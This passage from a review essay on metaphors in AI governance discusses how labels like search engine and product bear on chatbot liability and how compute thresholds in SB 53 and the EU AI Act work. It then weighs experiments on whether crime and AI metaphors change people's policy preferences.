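Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, such as users' posts. It does not protect a company that is itself an "information content provider", which means anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

If a chatbot is like a search engine, pointing people to what others have written, its maker can claim some protection under Section 230 even when the material is wrong. If the chatbot creates the material, its maker is a content provider and can be held liable for it. The LawAI review points out that losing the protection could make many chatbots much less profitable, because they invent facts. The Supreme Court could have clarified how Section 230 applies to algorithmic recommendations when it decided two cases in 2023, but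 it avoided the question in both.

In this dispute the comparison is nearly the legal test, so it could easily decide a case. Choosing one label for the whole product would be a mistake, though. "Search engine" fits quite well when a chatbot quotes a web page and links to it, but when the chatbot makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person, no other author has provided the information. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over such a false accusation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. OpenAI had not relied on Section 230, so the case did not test the comparison.

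Plaintiffs can also call a chatbot a product. Makers of defective products are often liable for the injuries those products cause, and governments already have agencies and procedures for product safety. Maas objects that regulation based on this frame may miss risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell, and that it suits injuries to consumers better than vaguer harms to fundamental rights.

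The main ruling on the product frame is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. The company compared the chatbot's output to protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept this comparison at such an early stage and let most of the suit go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

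That is a sensible way to use a comparison, because Conway only had to decide whether product law could apply to particular features of this chatbot, not what a chatbot is in general. But the product comparison fit this case easily, since it involved a consumer, a finished app and a death, so the case does not test Maas's objections. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the reasoning could be examined at trial or on appeal.

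### When a definition stops working

Maas doubts that legislators can avoid the problems with analogies by defining AI without comparing it to anything. Researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which may direct their attention to future threats. Courts in many countries also give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not read "frontier AI" as an engineer would.

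The larger danger is governance misspecification, which occurs when a term written into law no longer matches what the law was meant to govern. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could put them in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above set speeds, using speed as a proxy for military usefulness. The LawAI review criticizes those thresholds for treating the technology as far more static than it was. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so a fixed threshold covered more and more machines that nobody had meant to control, and officials had to keep raising it.

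Some AI laws now use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, in much the same way. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and the European Union's AI Act set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^25 floating-point operations |
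| Compute that counts | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Cumulative training compute, which under the Act's preamble includes generating synthetic data and fine-tuning |
| Above the line | The model is a "frontier model" | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities", which bring duties concerning systemic risk; the provider can contest this |
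| Below the line | The model is outside the definition | The European Commission can still designate the model on other grounds |

California's definition includes no capability test, so a very capable model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside it. This is an inference from the statute's wording, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

The law could still cover the model's developer. SB 53 also places duties on "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, at least one model above the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies only to new frontier models, so a company could release a powerful model below the threshold without one.

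The European threshold is less likely to exclude such a model, because any model that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would be above it, and the Commission can designate models that fall below it.

The export rules failed because ordinary computers became powerful enough to exceed the threshold. Training thresholds can fail in the opposite way, because training algorithms grow more efficient over time and strong models can then be trained with less compute than the threshold. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a developer match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25.

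Compute still has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it is much less open to dispute than a phrase like "advanced AI". Lawmakers can also revise a number fairly easily, though they may neglect to. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

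## Experiments on whether metaphors change policy preferences

Case histories can't prove that a metaphor changed a policy, because people may choose a metaphor to suit a policy they already want, as the supporters of Cyber Command may have done.

In an experiment, researchers write two versions of a text that differ only in the metaphor and randomly assign each reader to one of them. Random assignment means the two groups have, on average, the same politics, knowledge and opinions before they read. If the groups then differ in the policies they prefer by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the metaphor.

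### Crime as a beast or a virus

The study Maas relies on, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), reports five experiments on metaphors for crime. In the first, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half that it was a "virus infecting" it. A later verb also differed, with crime "lurking in" every neighborhood in the beast version and "plaguing" every neighborhood in the virus version. Both versions gave the same crime figures.

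The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Enforcement was proposed by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics.

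The other four experiments, which ran online, explored how this might work:

- **One word.** The reports differed only in calling crime a "beast" or a "virus". Enforcement got 71% and 54%. Nearly a third of the answers simply asked for more police, so the researchers reclassified those by what each person thought police officers were for. Enforcement then fell to 59% and 37%, which means that the majority changed with the metaphor.
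- **The word without the metaphor.** People gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Enforcement got 64% and 65%.
- **Looking for information.** People chose one of four topics to investigate. Police or prisons attracted 40% of those who had read about a beast and 22% of those who had read about a virus.
- **Metaphor last.** When the metaphor came in the final sentence, it had no effect on the information people sought.

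Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor influences how people interpret what they read next. For instance, the report's mention of the city's weakened "defense systems" may bring immunity to mind after "virus" but not after "beast". This is plausible, but the experiment that moved the metaphor to the end of the report measured only what people wanted to look up, not which policies they supported.

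### A failed replication and a reply

If readers of the beast metaphor favor enforcement more than readers of the virus metaphor, the beast might have raised support for it or the virus might have lowered it. To distinguish these effects, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a third version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without the report's other figurative language, such as "succumbed to crime". Participants ranked five policies after reading, and in the first two experiments they also ranked them beforehand.

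Steen and colleagues ran the first experiment in the Netherlands with 253 people and the other three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four. In the two experiments that measured opinion beforehand, support for enforcement rose after people read the report, whatever word it used for crime. The report's description of a city with a fast-growing crime problem seems to have mattered more than the metaphor in its first sentence.

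The first three experiments found no effect, but they were too small to rule out a small one. The researchers calculated that each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. They made the fourth experiment large enough to rule one out, and again found no effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They attributed the conflicting result to one of the five policies, which combined neighborhood watch programs with community outreach. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated this policy 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it from enforcement to reform and combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment with data from a new one. Enforcement was then chosen by 34.0% of people who had read about crime as a beast and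 29.6% of those who had read about it as a virus. Under the old classification, the virus group in the combined data had chosen enforcement more often.

This is fairly weak evidence. The direction of the effect depends on how one classifies a single ambiguous policy. The gap is also small. In a simple comparison of the two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, though the gap was statistically significant in a model that adjusted for age, sex and politics.

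Their second new experiment is more convincing because it left out the ambiguous policy. The 521 participants chose between more street patrols and school reform, and 61.0% chose patrols after the "beast" metaphor, compared with 53.4% after "virus". The table shows the share choosing enforcement in each experiment. The options varied between experiments, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

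| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, first experiment | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one-word metaphor | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, fourth experiment, first choices | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, reclassified | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

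The 2015 reply is also right that random assignment makes it unnecessary to measure opinion beforehand, and that "problem" is not a neutral word, since people rated a crime "problem" as less severe than a crime "beast" or "virus". But neither point explains why the beast and virus metaphors had the same effect as each other in Steen and colleagues' experiments.

In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), Christmann and Göhring returned to the original open question with 115 German students and graduates. The expected difference was significant only when they used a one-tailed test and excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

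A metaphor can probably change some people's answers about crime, but by a few percentage points rather than the 18 found in the first experiment. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that their metaphors made a bigger difference than political party. But in the two-policy experiment of 2015, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was almost three times as large as the gap between people who read different metaphors.

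Some writing on AI still treats the effect as strong. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, calls strategically chosen metaphors "highly persuasive" and cites a 2013 study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, among others, as evidence that such metaphors overcome fixed biases in politically divided communities. But in the 2011 experiments, Republicans' answers matched the metaphor they had read only 49% of the time, about the rate expected if it had no effect on them. Stone also asks researchers to draw on psychology and other fields to support their causal claims.

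### Humanlike language about AI

Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter more when readers need them to understand a subject. Most people understand crime well enough without a metaphor, but they might need one to understand AI.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. The researchers had edited each set of excerpts into two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think" and make decisions, while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

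Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed. There were 13 outcomes:

- how responsible the user, the developer and the AI itself are when AI causes harm (three outcomes);
- whether humans may lose control of AI;
- whether AI will match human doctors and teachers, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it will replace experts and human contact (six outcomes, plus one that combines them);
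- how well testing can make AI safe;
- whether AI is good or bad for society.

An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so it can also support "no effect". When the researchers pooled the two technologies, the data favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

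The results are less decisive for each technology separately. For language models, the evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favored an effect on the question about teachers. For recommendation systems, it favored no effect on ten outcomes and was inconclusive on three.

This is evidence against Sinha's view that describing AI in human terms distorts people's understanding of it, at least if one reading is supposed to be enough. It is weaker evidence about whether metaphors change policy preferences, because saying that a model "thinks" is much vaguer than comparing it to a bomb or a power grid, and none of the 13 outcomes was support for a law.

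The remaining 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Because one session of reading can change people's views, the finding that humanlike language did not change them is more informative.

The result on society is more reliable than the one on testing because the question about society was the same before and after the dangers text. The questions about testing were different, so some of that change may come from the questions. No comparison group answered the same questions after reading something else about danger. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the text changed views about loss of control, and it favored no change in views about whether users and developers are to blame for harm.

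The dangers text included a comparison with nuclear weapons, but the experiment doesn't show that the analogy changed anyone's mind, because the text also contained different facts and arguments from the others. To isolate the analogy's effect, researchers would need to test two versions of the same warning, one with the comparison and one without.

### Echoes, amplifiers and Pandora's box

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, has tested metaphors for bias in AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, published in May 2026, draws on three online surveys of 7,867 US adults from July 2022 to March 2023. Some participants read a short message and others read nothing.

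One message called the bias in AI results an "echo" of society's biases. This made no significant difference by itself, but when the message also described how power is distributed in society, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than among people who had read nothing. Another metaphor, which described AI as amplifying bias, reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4.0% and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%, although the increase was only marginally significant.

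These results show little about the effect of the metaphors themselves, because the messages also defined AI, explained that people are involved in making it, and stated that biased results can cause harm. People who read those statements would probably be more likely to agree with them than people who read nothing. FrameWorks Institute's "echo" and "amplify" messages were almost identical apart from the metaphor, so comparing the groups that read them would have been a better test. The published results compare each group only with the one that read nothing.

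The surveys also asked about support for policies, such as making companies get permission before they train AI on personal data. But the published results cover only people's understanding of AI and bias. In separate interviews, people who had read about amplification suggested more government regulation, training for programmers, and media literacy classes. Those interviews compared answers before and after reading and had no control group.

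The FrameWorks research is more useful as evidence about where metaphors come from. The researchers began with the ideas they wanted the public to accept, including support for regulating AI, and then looked for metaphors that would help. In early interviews, they tried comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a router saw. In August 2026, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* recommended "echo" and "amplify" to advocates and policy leaders.

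In this case, people openly chose metaphors to fit a goal they already had. The metaphors could still change other people's views, because an advocate who already wants regulation may use one to persuade somebody who doesn't.

Another experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), did measure support for policies, through a nationally representative online survey about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text that framed AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read one that framed it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs made no difference on their own, but the effect of the text depended on which picture came with it.

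Only "Pandora's box" is a metaphor, though, and the two frames also differ in whether they present AI as good or bad. The experiment shows that presenting AI as promising or dangerous can change support for it, but not that a metaphor would do so if the message were otherwise the same.

### Repetition, officials and judges

Someone who follows the news may have heard about the "AI race" hundreds of times, and Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up through repetition. The 2011 experiments suggest how. People who had read that crime was a beast were more likely to look for information about police and prisons, and what they found might have strengthened their first impression.

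None of these studies tested the effect of repetition by exposing people to a metaphor over weeks or months. Repetition could also have less effect in a real debate than in a laboratory, because people hear rival metaphors too. Someone who hears AI called both a tool and an alien may not change their views much.

The objection is strongest for foundational metaphors, which people may no longer notice. An officer who has heard cyberspace called a domain for a decade is unlikely to change their mind after reading one more paragraph that calls it that. An experiment would find no effect, even if the metaphor had shaped the officer's views years earlier.

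Metaphors might also affect policy through a small number of officials and judges, whom these studies did not test. Officials often know the subject well and have advisers and interests of their own, so a single word may influence them less than it influences a student reading about Addison. But any influence on them could have much larger consequences. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff briefings that differ only in the metaphor used.

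Courts differ even more from the experiments. Few participants in the 2011 experiments thought the metaphor had influenced them, whereas lawyers argue openly about comparisons. Judges also have to give written reasons, as Alsup and Chhabria did when they disagreed about the comparison to schoolchildren. A comparison can also decide a case by determining how the law applies, as it could under Section 230, whatever the judge associates with the words.

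The experiments are mainly relevant to the political agenda stage of Maas's five stages, where public opinion matters. They are also indirectly relevant to the choice of remedies, since the crime studies asked ordinary people to choose among policies. They provide no direct evidence about invention, academic study, or legislation and the courts.
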